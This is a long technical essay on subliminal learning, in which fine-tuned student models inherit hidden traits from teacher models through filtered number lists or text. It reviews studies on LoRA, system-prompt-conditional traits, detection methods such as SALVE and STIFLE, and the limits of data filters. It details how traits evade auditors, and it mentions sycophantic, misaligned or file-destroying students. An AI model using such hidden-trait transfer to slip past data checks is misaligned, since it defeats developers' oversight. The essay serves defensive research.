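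A student does not always pick up the trait, even when it and the teacher start as copies of the same model. Zhang and Chen trained a network to recognize both digits and clothes, then trained one copy, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. The student, another copy of the original, learned to match the teacher's outputs on digits only. In a very narrow network, the student made the clothing mistake 41% as often as the teacher. In two convolutional networks (a standard design for images), the student hardly ever made the mistake, because the weights changed by the teacher's training on clothes barely affected the outputs for digits.

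### The dispute over LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model. Many developers use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to add to them. For one matrix of weights $W_0$, the result is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The number $r$ is the rank. A matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 contains 16 million weights, but at rank 8 the matrices $B$ and $A$ together contain just 64,000 numbers. A low rank therefore restricts the student to simple changes.

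In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open Chinese model, at different LoRA ranks on 10,000 number lists from a teacher with a favourite animal. For wolves, the model's rate was 8.9% before training. After training, it was 1.0% at rank 2, 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32, 22.0% at rank 256 and 10.3% at rank 512. Other animals peaked at different ranks, and full fine-tuning had no effect. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile by-product of LoRA.

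They also found that it depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Qwen's default prompt tells the model that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The researchers trained students with one system prompt and tested them with others. These are the rates for wolves at rank 32:

| System prompt in training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested as "ChatGPT" | Tested with an empty prompt |
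|---|---|---|---|
| "Qwen" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "ChatGPT" | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

The student trained as "ChatGPT" named wolves nearly every time under that prompt and almost never under the "Qwen" prompt. A developer who tested it only as "Qwen" would have found no sign of the trait. The 19.9% in the first row probably isn't transfer, since the student trained with an empty prompt had almost the same rate when tested as "ChatGPT".

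Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA correction on and off at individual words. For cats and eagles, most of the effect remained when the correction was active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and very little remained when it was active everywhere else. The student had apparently linked the preference to that word, which appeared in every training example.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected the finding that the effect is weak at low ranks. Low ranks need a higher learning rate, which means larger training steps. When the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256 for all four animals they tried. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

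Students pick up traits more readily with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, but other factors also help. With 10,000 lists, a rank-256 student barely picked up the preference until Feng and colleagues added a penalty on large corrections. With the penalty, it picked up the preference at least about as well as a rank-8 student trained without it. More data also strengthened the effect, as long as the examples were new rather than repeated. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than rank-2 LoRA to transmit the trait.

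Feng and colleagues suspect that all these measures favour simple solutions. A student with plenty of freedom can learn the teacher's number habits one at a time, but a restricted student has to reproduce them by making only a few changes, and acting like a model that loves cats may be the simplest way to do that. A result in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery* (2026) fits this idea. AI agents found that high-rank LoRA passed on a preference for cats more strongly when they applied it only to a model's early layers, and the human researchers confirmed this for five animals. The explanation is still a hypothesis. Developers often restrict fine-tuning to prevent unwanted changes in behaviour, but in these experiments doing so made this change more likely.

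Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got transfer under full fine-tuning with only 10,000 lists, using Pythia-160M, a small open model, as the student. The result depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With AdamW, a standard optimizer that rescales the change for each weight, nothing transferred at any of the eight learning rates they tried. With plain gradient descent, preferences for dogs and lions both transferred, though more weakly than with LoRA.

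After training, the probability these students gave to each token of ordinary text had typically fallen by a factor of 3 to 55, so nobody would want to use them. The experiment disproves the claim that subliminal learning needs LoRA, but it provides little evidence of how often full fine-tuning would pass on a trait in normal use.

### Students with different starting weights

Cloud and colleagues had found that number lists did not transmit traits between models with different starting weights. This suggested that training a student from a different family would be a simple defence. Tang and colleagues tested it on a much larger scale in October 2026. They used Pythia variants that share or differ in random starting weights and in the order of their pretraining data, along with models from another family, OLMo. The teachers were copies of these models fine-tuned to prefer a certain animal,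 and the students trained on the teachers' number lists.

The researchers measured the probability of the animal's name as the next word in sentences such as "My favorite animal is the". They counted a run as a success only if the student beat every control student, all of which had trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The gains in the table are for successful runs only.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat all controls | Median gain (percentage points) | Largest gain (percentage points) |
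|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Changing the model clearly helps prevent the student from picking up the trait. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, four runs in five failed to beat the controls, and half of the rest gained less than a percentage point. But 5,010 runs beat the controls, and chance would rarely have produced more than 586. The largest gain among the roughly 26,000 runs, which used many different training settings, was 61.1 points, but only about one run in a hundred gained more than 9.4 points.

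Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. The OLMo models showed hardly any of this damage. When the OLMo teacher and student differed in both starting weights and pretraining data, 37% of the runs beat the controls, with a median gain of 2.5 points and a maximum of 12.2.

It can be hard to know whether two models started from different weights. Some of the published Pythia variants were supposed to have done so, but Tang and colleagues found that these models shared the same starting weights. They had to train new variants to make the comparison.

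Transfer between two models can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. Tang and colleagues compared model versions saved at different points in pretraining and found that some were good teachers but poor students, or the reverse. In other experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher from a different model passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model.

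However, the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, so the student learned part of the trait directly from them. In a related test, the researchers left the names out of the training objective, and almost none of the trait passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one.

Traits seem to pass between different models more easily through meaningful text than through lists of numbers. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which teachers with a preference answered everyday requests and a filter removed every visible reference to that preference. Students from other model families still acquired it, but language models and people could often spot subtle traces of it in the remaining text, which may explain the transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that preference data selected with a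 small OLMo model, using Aden-Ali and colleagues' method, also affected four unrelated models.

### How can numbers carry a preference?

A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the average change in activations when a model gets an instruction such as "You love cats." This average change is a steering vector. Adding it to the activations of a model without the instruction makes that model behave much as if it had the instruction.

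A teacher passed on the trait when it had the vector but no instruction, and passed on almost nothing when it had the instruction but the researchers had removed the vector. Training gave the students a similar vector, and undoing that change removed more than half of the effect. The vectors also helped to predict which preferences would transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested in Qwen (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), the vector never made the model name the animal, and the students acquired none of these four preferences.

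This account covers a case the theorem leaves out. The theorem concerns a teacher whose weights have changed, but the owl-loving teacher has exactly the student's weights plus an instruction. If the instruction works like a fixed vector added to the activations, a small change to the weights can imitate it. The account may also explain why transfer between models is weak. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, so a vector that helps a model predict its own biased numbers may not help it predict another model's. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that OLMo's vectors made its predictions of Qwen's numbers worse.

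Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, asked whether a model connects an animal to particular numbers because of their meaning (cats supposedly have nine lives) or because of an accident of its weights. They added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful connections, but the shift in preferences grew by a factor of 1.9 in the Gemma model and 1.3 in Llama.

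Hadley and Gultepe concluded that accidental connections play a key role, and that the teacher and student must therefore have the same starting weights. The role of accidental connections is plausible, but Tang and colleagues' results contradict the requirement for the same starting weights. Hadley and Gultepe also found a steering vector only in students whose teachers had been steered directly, not in those whose teachers had been given an instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues did their main experiments on other models, so the vector may explain the effect in only some models.

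Tang and colleagues tested whether number frequencies alone could pass on the trait. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists. They then replaced every number in an unbiased model's lists with a random draw from those frequencies, so the new lists preserved only how common each number was in the teacher's output. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in three Pythia models for four animals, and 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. When the researchers assigned the same set of frequencies to different numbers, most of the effect disappeared, so it matters which numbers are common.

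The high Pythia figures call for caution because the biased teachers in this test usually stopped after one number, so their lists had hardly any order to lose, while the artificial lists had about ten numbers each. For dogs in Pythia-160M, the artificial lists retained 62% of the effect at full length but only 29% when cut to a single number. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling numbers among a teacher's responses, which keeps their frequencies the same, greatly reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano. The signal evidently takes different forms in different models, so a developer who checks for one form could miss another.

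### The student's weights as auxiliary information

In the model with two weights, the training input (1, −1) reveals only the difference between the teacher's weights, which is −1. Training on it can't change the sum of the student's weights, because every step lowers one by as much as it raises the other. A student that starts at (0, 0) keeps a sum of 0 and ends at (−0.5, 0.5), but one that starts at (0, 3) keeps a sum of 3 and ends at the teacher's weights, (1, 2).

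If the trait depends on the first weight, this one training example weakens the trait in one student and copies it perfectly into the other. The second student's weights acted as auxiliary information by supplying the missing fact (the sum), just as the voter list supplied the missing name in the Massachusetts case. The same dataset can therefore be harmless to one student but not to another.

Changing the base model reduces the risk, by a lot in most of Tang and colleagues' runs, but does not remove it. It is like giving the hospital file to someone who probably doesn't have the voter list. A developer with one student in mind can at least train it and test it under more than one system prompt. Someone who publishes a dataset can't do this for every model that others might train on it, some of which don't exist yet.

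## Can better tests find a trait in filtered data?

Language models and people have mostly failed to find traits by reading filtered data, so researchers have developed tests that also use the student's base model. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) defines the general task as predicting, from a dataset and a base model, whether training on the data will cause unwanted behaviour. Unlike a hospital releasing anonymized records, which can't know what other lists its readers have, a developer who plans to train a particular student already has its weights and can use them to try to detect the trait before training.

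### Working back to a hidden prompt

In many of the experiments, the teacher is the base model with a hidden system prompt, such as an instruction to love owls. Hu, Koyejo and Potts point out in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that the teacher's number lists should in theory reveal this prompt. Anyone with the same base model can give it different candidate prompts and calculate how probable the lists are under each, and the teacher's own prompt should make them most probable.

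For example, suppose the hidden prompt makes the model choose 7 with probability 60% and 3 with probability 40%, while another prompt makes the two equally likely. A single 7 is weak evidence, since it is only 1.2 times as probable under the hidden prompt as under the other. Over 1,000 numbers these small differences multiply, and a typical sequence is about 500 million times as probable under the hidden prompt.

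In general, if $s^*$ is the hidden prompt and $s$ is a candidate, the average penalty for a response (minus the logarithm of its probability) is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = H + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{s^*} \,\|\, p_s\right).$$

Here $p_s$ stands for the model's probabilities under prompt $s$, and $H$ does not depend on the candidate. The last term measures how far the candidate's probabilities are from those of the hidden prompt. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when the two sets are identical, so no candidate can beat the hidden prompt. Hu and colleagues also prove that in an idealized model with exact arithmetic, two different prompts almost never tie.

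The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data sampled directly from the model's probabilities. The real datasets had 10,000 examples, the researchers filtered them for format, and the sampling software often left out unlikely tokens. The proof also doesn't show how much higher the hidden prompt will score than other prompts, or how to find it among all possible prompts.

To search for it, Hu and colleagues developed a method called SALVE, which has three steps.

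1. A model converts each token of a prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers. SALVE puts 128 vectors in place of the system prompt and adjusts them by gradient descent to make the dataset as probable as possible. The vectors don't have to correspond to any words, and the model's weights stay fixed.
2. With these vectors in place, the software asks the model to repeat its system prompt. This turns the vectors into readable text.
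3. The model often replies with a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant", so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. It samples 16 possible next sentences for each of four partial prompts, scores all 64 on 256 training examples, and keeps the best four. After 12 rounds it returns the best prompt from any round.

Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times on each of four sets of number lists, one each from teacher models prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles and owls. Of the 20 recovered prompts, 18 named the teacher's animal. One from the cat data described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Given the recovered prompts, the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, named the teacher's animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% under the original prompts and 5% under Qwen's default prompt.

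LARGO, an earlier method with the same first two steps, named the animal in 17 of 20 runs. Seven other methods never named it. In one of them, a language model read examples from the data, proposed prompts, and used their scores to propose new ones. For the cat data, it suggested a "strict numeric puzzle solver". The same method succeeded in all five runs when the hidden prompt told the teacher to use only the digits 6 and 7, a pattern anyone can see in the lists. Several of the other methods found gibberish prompts that made the data more probable but gave no clue to the trait.

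### Data that had looked safe

Hu and colleagues also trained students on these kinds of lists. The training hardly changed the favourite animals of two Llama models, even at the learning rate that produced the largest effect. A developer who tested these students would probably have concluded that the lists were harmless, but SALVE could still recover the animal from the lists.

The researchers suspected that the usual LoRA training was a poor way for these students to learn something that had come from a prompt, so they tried two changes. First, they added 16 random tokens or a few emojis to the student's system prompt, in both training and testing, which gave training more places to store something like an instruction. Second, they trained only the table that converts tokens into vectors. Both changes brought out the animal preference in the Llama models. Training a table of the same size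 at the output end of the model had less effect.

Hadley and Gultepe had already got a very different result with one of these two models, Llama 3.1 8B. Their students named the target animal nearly 100% of the time after training on lists from a prompted teacher. The researchers had used 30,000 lists rather than 10,000 and had not excluded unlikely tokens when sampling, though it isn't clear which difference mattered.

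These results are the closest match to re-identification in the research on filtered data. Sweeney bought the voter list but left the Massachusetts hospital file unchanged, and Hu and colleagues altered the training but not the Llama lists. In both cases the data already contained the information, but earlier users had no way to extract it.

The choice of optimizer can also hide a trait. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues trained LoRA students with plain gradient descent and with Adam, a close relative of AdamW. Both groups fitted the number lists about equally well, but only the students trained with Adam picked up the preference. With plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients had masked the signal. Tang and colleagues found the reverse in a fully fine-tuned Pythia model, so a developer can't assume either optimizer is safe, and the absence of a trait in a student trained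 with one is weak evidence about what the other would produce.

### Traits that did not come from a prompt

SALVE looks for a prompt that explains the data, but many traits don't come from a prompt. The sycophancy in OLMo 3, for example, came from training. Hu and colleagues tested a closer case by biasing the teacher with a learned steering vector. SALVE then named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36 runs, it found a prompt that named the animal but rejected it because a different prompt fitted the data better. A more thorough search wouldn't help in those 36 runs, because the prompt that best fits the data doesn't have to mention the trait.

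Some of the 22 successes would not have helped an auditor much either. One recovered prompt for a dog-loving teacher was a yes-or-no question about whether all dogs should be spayed or neutered. It counted as a success because it contained the word "dogs", but someone who didn't already know the teacher's trait might not have guessed it from that question.

SALVE did better on preference data. The researchers used Aden-Ali and colleagues' method to select 25,000 of 740,000 existing response pairs to make students either sycophantic or misaligned. They ran SALVE three times with each of five models. A language model then read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how the training data might change a model's behaviour. For almost every model, at least one of the three prompts usually led to a correct guess. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost never did, so false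 alarms for these two traits were rare.

This is the best evidence that SALVE could be useful outside toy experiments, because the traits are serious and most of the models were unrelated to the model that selected the data. Still, the prompts contained many invented details. One sycophancy prompt included a promise to give only compliments, followed by a warning about being very judgmental about carbohydrates. An auditor has to decide which of these describes the trait.

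### Comparing several datasets from one teacher

A developer who has several datasets from the same teacher can look for what they have in common. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, STIFLE, that does this with the student's weights. It first fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and records how the weights change. A dataset of computer code and one of news summaries should teach different skills, but if the teacher's trait is in everything it writes, both should push the weights in the trait's direction by a similar amount.

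Averaging the changes is not enough to find that direction, because the skills usually change the weights more than the trait does. STIFLE therefore also takes into account how much each part varies between datasets. Here is an invented example with one trait, one skill and three datasets:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the trait's direction | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |
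| Change in the skill's direction | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10.67 | 0.56 |

The average change is six times as large in the skill's direction as in the trait's. After division by the variance, the trait's part is almost 90 times as large as the skill's. For millions of weights, the same calculation is

$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta},$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change in the weights, $S$ is a matrix that records how the changes vary between datasets, and $\hat{u}$ is the estimated direction of the trait.

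Egan and colleagues prove that this direction is close to the true one under three assumptions:

- The trait pushes the weights the same way in every dataset, and its strength varies much less, relative to its size, than that of any skill the datasets share.
- Datasets that teach more of a skill don't systematically carry more or less of the trait.
- The datasets are varied enough that changes specific to a single task cancel out in the average.

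The third assumption can hold only roughly in practice. For example, the average of nine unrelated changes of equal size is still a third as large as each change. A developer also can't check the first two assumptions directly without knowing which direction corresponds to the trait.

The researchers tested the method on ten kinds of strictly filtered data from teachers with a favourite animal, including code, maths reasoning, news summaries and lists of colours, minerals and people's names. A language model acting as judge removed every Lionel and Leo, and even every Alison, from the lion-loving teacher's lists of names. It rejected more than three-quarters of the lists that had passed the earlier format check. The remaining names still strongly transmitted the preference, as they did for all nine animals tested. The news summaries were less consistent. A preference for whales passed to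 the student nearly every time, but a preference for giraffes didn't pass at all.

To test STIFLE fairly, Egan and colleagues estimated the trait's direction from nine kinds of data and removed that direction from a student trained on the tenth. They report that this eliminated the preference without harming task performance, although they had no suitable measure of performance for code. Since the tenth dataset played no part in the estimate, the datasets evidently shared this direction.

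A developer also needs to find out what the direction does. Egan and colleagues changed the student's weights by several times the amount needed to remove the trait, and the student began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. At this strength it also did badly at its original task, and larger changes made it incoherent. The theorem doesn't explain why pushing the weights away from the trait made the student mention the animal more.

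Egan and colleagues say that STIFLE is a screening procedure and does not certify anything. The calculation always produces some direction, even if the teacher has no trait, so someone has to judge whether it represents a disposition or just a skill. They argue that the cases STIFLE would miss are mostly harmless, because a student won't reliably inherit a trait that appears in only some of the data. I don't find this very reassuring, because a student that destroys files in only one kind of task could still do a lot of damage. They acknowledge that they haven't tested traits that appear only under certain conditions, and all their experiments used one base model, rank-8 LoRA and the same animal instruction for every task.

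### Gradients and activations

Other tests run the data through the base model without training it. Hadley and Gultepe compared the model's average activations on a biased teacher's number lists with those on ordinary lists, and found no sign of the animal. They also calculated the gradients, which show how training on the lists would begin to change the model. When they had biased the teacher with a steering vector, the gradients pointed slightly towards that vector, more clearly in Gemma than in Llama. They found nothing useful in the gradients when the bias came from a prompt.

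Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, using Qwen, did find a weak but consistent signal in the gradients for a prompted teacher. But both they and Hadley and Gultepe compared the gradients with a vector they already had. Hadley and Gultepe say they would have been unlikely to identify the trait without the right vectors in advance. A developer worried about an unknown trait has no such vector.

### What is a negative result worth?

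How much a negative result should reassure a developer depends on how often the test catches a trait that is present. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a dataset carries a trait, and uses a test that never gives false alarms. If the test catches 90% of traits, as SALVE did with prompted animal preferences, a negative result lowers the chance from 20% to about 2%. If it catches only 20%, as SALVE did when the teacher's bias came from a vector, the chance falls only to about 17%. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer for a trait that arose by accident in ordinary training, because Hu and colleagues studied only datasets they had deliberately built to carry a trait.

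Faint traits are harder to detect. When Hu and colleagues mixed biased number lists with unbiased ones, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same ratio that began to affect a Qwen student, so it was roughly as sensitive as training the student. A trait too faint to detect in 10,000 examples might still affect a student that trains on a million.

A dataset may also carry several traits. Hu and colleagues warn that a single recovered prompt may describe only the most noticeable effects of the data, and suggest splitting the data and recovering a prompt from each part. Similarly, if a teacher had two traits that were equally consistent across its datasets, STIFLE's formula would return one direction that blended them.

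A developer can also train the student and then examine it. *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes a way to expose hidden biases in a finished model by comparing it with its base model. The method requires access to both models, and the researchers tried it only on preferences for an animal and a brand. Examining the finished student avoids having to predict what training will do, but the result may not apply to the version people use.

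In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) studied quantization, which saves memory by storing each of a model's weights with fewer bits. They trained Qwen student models on number lists from a teacher model that favoured pandas, then compressed the students from 16 bits per weight to 4 with two common methods, HQQ and NF4. The table shows how likely each version was to name the panda as its favourite animal.

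| Version | Students of the panda-loving teacher | Students of a neutral teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 53–56% | 17% |
| 4 bits, HQQ | 61–67% | 17% |
| 4 bits, NF4 | 28–30% | 18% |

The two methods introduced rounding errors of almost exactly the same size but changed the preference in opposite directions. Both preserved more than 99% of what training had added to the weights, so measuring only this would have shown little difference between them. The preference was much steadier in students that had learned it from text that openly mentioned pandas, at 50% to 53% in both 4-bit versions.

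The study covers one model and one animal, and the preference was detectable in every version in the table, so testing only for its presence would have given the right answer each time. But a developer who measured a trait at 16 bits and judged it weak enough to tolerate could find it stronger in the compressed model.

Running more tests helps only if they can detect different things. The seven methods that failed on Hu and colleagues' number lists never named the animal in 20 runs each. A developer who had tried only those seven would have had 140 negative results for data from teachers prompted to think about the animal all the time.

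## Could any filter certify that data carry no trait?

SALVE and STIFLE both need the student's base model. An ordinary content filter needs only the examples, so a developer could run it once and give the filtered data to anyone. The strongest possible claim for such a filter is that no student trained on the data it passes will acquire an unwanted trait.

If "no trait" means no trait in any possible student, no filter that keeps some data can certify it, because the same data can affect students differently. In the model with two weights, the same training input lowered the first weight of one student and raised that of another. Any input that affects a weight at all will raise it in some student, so almost any example could strengthen a trait in one student or another.

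A fairer version of the claim is that any student trained on the filtered data will turn out the same as if a teacher without the trait had written the data. A filter that guaranteed this for every student and every trait would certify the data. There are four arguments that reading the examples is not enough to guarantee it.

### Small differences add up

A trait can affect permitted text by making some of it slightly more likely. The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P(y)$ is the probability that a teacher with the trait writes $y$, and $Q(y)$ is the probability that a teacher without it does, then

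$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

In words, take the text that the teacher with the trait writes, ask how many times as probable that teacher makes it, and average the logarithm of the answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is called a nat. For a teacher that chooses 7 with probability 60% and 3 with probability 40%, compared with one that chooses them equally often, the divergence is

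$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.109 - 0.089 = 0.020 \text{ nats}.$$

The probabilities of independent examples multiply, so their logarithms add. The divergence for $n$ examples is therefore $n$ times the divergence for one, and the divergence for 1,000 such numbers is 20 nats.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu and colleagues calculated the average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability) of number lists from teachers prompted to love an animal. The loss was 0.410 under the teachers' own prompts and 0.516 under Qwen's default prompt, a gap of 0.106 nats. The gap was similar for all four animals, from 0.097 for dogs to 0.112 for owls.

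These figures must be averages per token. If 0.410 were the loss for a whole response, a typical response would have a probability of $e^{-0.41}$, or 66%, and the teacher would write much the same list nearly every time. One of the sample responses consists of eight three-digit numbers. Counting each digit, comma and space as a token, it has 38 tokens, which gives the following totals:

| Amount of data | Total gap (nats) | Times as probable under the hidden prompt |
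|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.106 | 1.1 |
| One list | 4.0 | 56 |
| Ten lists | 40 | $3 \times 10^{17}$ |
| 10,000 lists | 40,280 | about $10^{17{,}500}$ |

For someone who can calculate a list's probability under both prompts, a single list is fair evidence of which prompt the teacher had, and all 10,000 lists leave no doubt. A reader who has neither prompt sees only lists of numbers.

The totals are rough and probably overstate the true divergence, because the sampling software left out unlikely tokens. But even if the true divergence were a hundredth as large, 10,000 lists would still add up to about 400 nats. When the hidden prompt told the teacher to use only the digits 6 and 7, a pattern anyone can see, the measured gap was 1.08 nats per token, only about ten times the gap for the pattern nobody can see.

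A filter that checks examples one at a time has to allow some difference in each, and the total difference it allows grows with the dataset. Even a tolerance of 0.001 nats per example allows a total of 1,000 nats over a million examples. Privacy losses add up over many releases in the same way.

The filter could instead examine the whole dataset, for instance by comparing how often each number appears with how often a teacher without the trait would use it. That would catch some signals, but the filter would need that teacher, or at least its probabilities, and would no longer rely only on the examples.

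A stronger objection to this argument is that a source can be identifiable from data without a student learning from it. KL divergence measures what an ideal observer could find out, and a student is not an ideal observer. SALVE could name the animal from lists that hardly changed the Llama students. Much of the gap may also have nothing to do with the animal. One method that produced gibberish prompts reduced the loss to 0.452, closing 60% of the gap, without ever naming the animal.

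So a large divergence doesn't prove that a student will acquire the trait. But a certificate has to prove that the student won't, and the same Llama models did pick up the preference once Hu and colleagues trained them differently.

### Nobody can list every trait

A filter needs a criterion for what to remove. NVIDIA's keyword patterns targeted nationalism, and Gisler and colleagues' word lists targeted particular animals. Data that pass either filter could still make a student model sycophantic. The developers of OLMo 3 would have needed to think of sycophancy before they could filter for it, and even then they would have found little to remove, because hardly any of the examples displayed it.

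A developer who knows the teacher's trait still may not know which trait to look for in the student. Zhao and Zhong found that some other answer usually gained more in the student than the teacher's favourite did, even after they filtered out explicit mentions of the favourite. In 508 of the 678 tests where this happened, at least one of the answers that gained more was closely related to the favourite, such as another shade of green. In the other 170, every answer that gained more came from a different group. A developer who checked only the favourite and its close relatives would have missed the largest change in each of those 170 tests.

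A filter designed around the attitude a teacher is told to take can also target the wrong thing. Kim and Choi replaced "You love" with "You hate" before an animal's name in the instructions of models that judged a student's number lists. The judges largely kept their preferences for larger or smaller numbers, which seemed to come mostly from the mention of the animal. Judges told to hate the animal still passed on a preference in three of six tests, compared with five of six for those told to love it.

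Aden-Ali and colleagues' theory suggests that the list of traits has no natural end. It represents each training example $i$ as a vector $\psi_i$ and the behaviour described by a system prompt $s$ as a direction $v_s$. The dot product of the two is roughly how much the prompt would raise the log-probability of the example. Training on the whole dataset pushes a model towards the behaviour if

$$v_s \cdot \sum_i \psi_i > 0.$$

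The vectors need about 10,000 dimensions to capture much of what a language model does. Unless the sum is exactly zero, it has a positive dot product with about half of all possible directions. If the theory is roughly right, every dataset that teaches anything also pushes the student slightly towards a huge range of other behaviours. Most of these pushes will be tiny or harmless, but a filter could not remove them all without also removing what the dataset teaches.

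Developers may care about only a fairly short list of traits, including deception, sycophancy and resistance to shutdown, and a test for one trait may give some warning of related traits. Zhao and Zhong found that gains were concentrated among related answers in all 30 settings they tried. Choosing tests from such a list is sensible, but the results support a claim only about the traits on it, much as k-anonymity protects people only against recipients who use the listed quasi-identifiers.

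Covering unlisted cases is possible in principle. Differential privacy covers attacks nobody has thought of, but it does so by bounding the process that produces the output.

### Filtering can add a signal

A filter can turn a neutral teacher's data into a biased teacher's data just by deleting examples. Suppose a teacher with no trait writes 7 and 3 equally often, and a filter keeps every 7 and two-thirds of the 3s. Of every six numbers, the filter keeps three 7s and two 3s, so 60% of the remaining numbers are 7s, the same proportion that the hidden prompt produced in the earlier example.

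This works for any kind of output. If the filter keeps $y$ with probability $a(y)$, the probability of $y$ in the filtered data is

$$\frac{Q(y)\,a(y)}{\sum_{y'} Q(y')\,a(y')}.$$

In rejection sampling, a filter keeps each text $y$ from a distribution $Q$ with probability $a(y)$ proportional to $P(y)/Q(y)$, so the texts it keeps follow the distribution $P$. For long texts, a filter would have to discard nearly everything to reproduce $P$ exactly, but it can bring the data closer to $P$ while discarding much less. Aden-Ali and colleagues used this kind of selection to choose their subsets of ordinary preference data.

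A filter is most likely to do this when it is itself a model with the trait. In one version of their experiment, Magistrali and colleagues fine-tuned the student only on the number lists that the biased judge scored highest, much as a filter keeps only the best examples. The student's preference for the judge's animal rose slightly, by 0.9 points for cats, 2.0 for lions and 1.0 for pandas. Preference training, which also used the lowest-scoring lists, raised it by 5.5 points for cats and 9.5 for lions, but by only 0.3 for pandas.

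Repeated filtering can strengthen the signal. Magistrali and colleagues compared students fine-tuned on the lists a judge scored highest with students fine-tuned on those it scored lowest. They then had each student write new lists for the judge to score, and trained the students again. The gap in preference between the two groups grew from 1.2 to 1.9 points for cats and from 2.3 to 3.7 for lions.

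The judge in these experiments scored each list by comparing its internal probabilities with those of the same model without the bias. Most model filters instead write a verdict. When Magistrali and colleagues had the judge choose between two lists in writing, transfer was weaker, and a judge biased only by its system prompt had no reliable effect in the expected direction.

The best defence is to use a filter that does not share the trait. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge and the student came from different model families. In two settings, they also removed from the scores only the part on which two judges with different favourite animals disagreed, and this stopped the transfer. But a developer needs a second judge that lacks the trait to do this.

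Even a fixed rule, such as a list of banned words, can remove examples in a way that depends on the teacher's preferences, as the keyword filter did in the file-deletion experiment. It's impossible to tell how much this happened from the surviving examples alone, because the evidence is in the ones that were removed.

### Differences that inspection cannot find

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some differences between sources cannot be detected by any efficient inspection of their outputs, according to *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) and *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025).

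These results concern the worst case. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that some of the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, and there is no evidence that traits from ordinary training are hidden so thoroughly. Kalai and colleagues point out that the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs can reveal information that the outputs alone do not. Still, a certificate that holds for every possible teacher would have to cover the worst case. Limiting it to ordinary teachers would require a definition of "ordinary".

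There is also a limit to how much such a difference could matter, because training a student and then questioning it is itself an efficient test of a dataset. If no efficient test could tell two datasets apart, students trained on them would not differ measurably. The danger is therefore that the student has information the filter lacks. A filter that reads only the examples can't rule this out, because it has no access to the student's weights.

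### What a filter can certify

A filter can certify some facts about data without any information about the student model. If it accepts only lists of up to ten numbers with at most three digits each, every list it passes has that format. If it rejects every example containing "owl", the word does not appear in the remaining data. Such certificates are useful for keeping information such as passwords or customers' names out of a dataset, but they don't cover the effects of training on the text.

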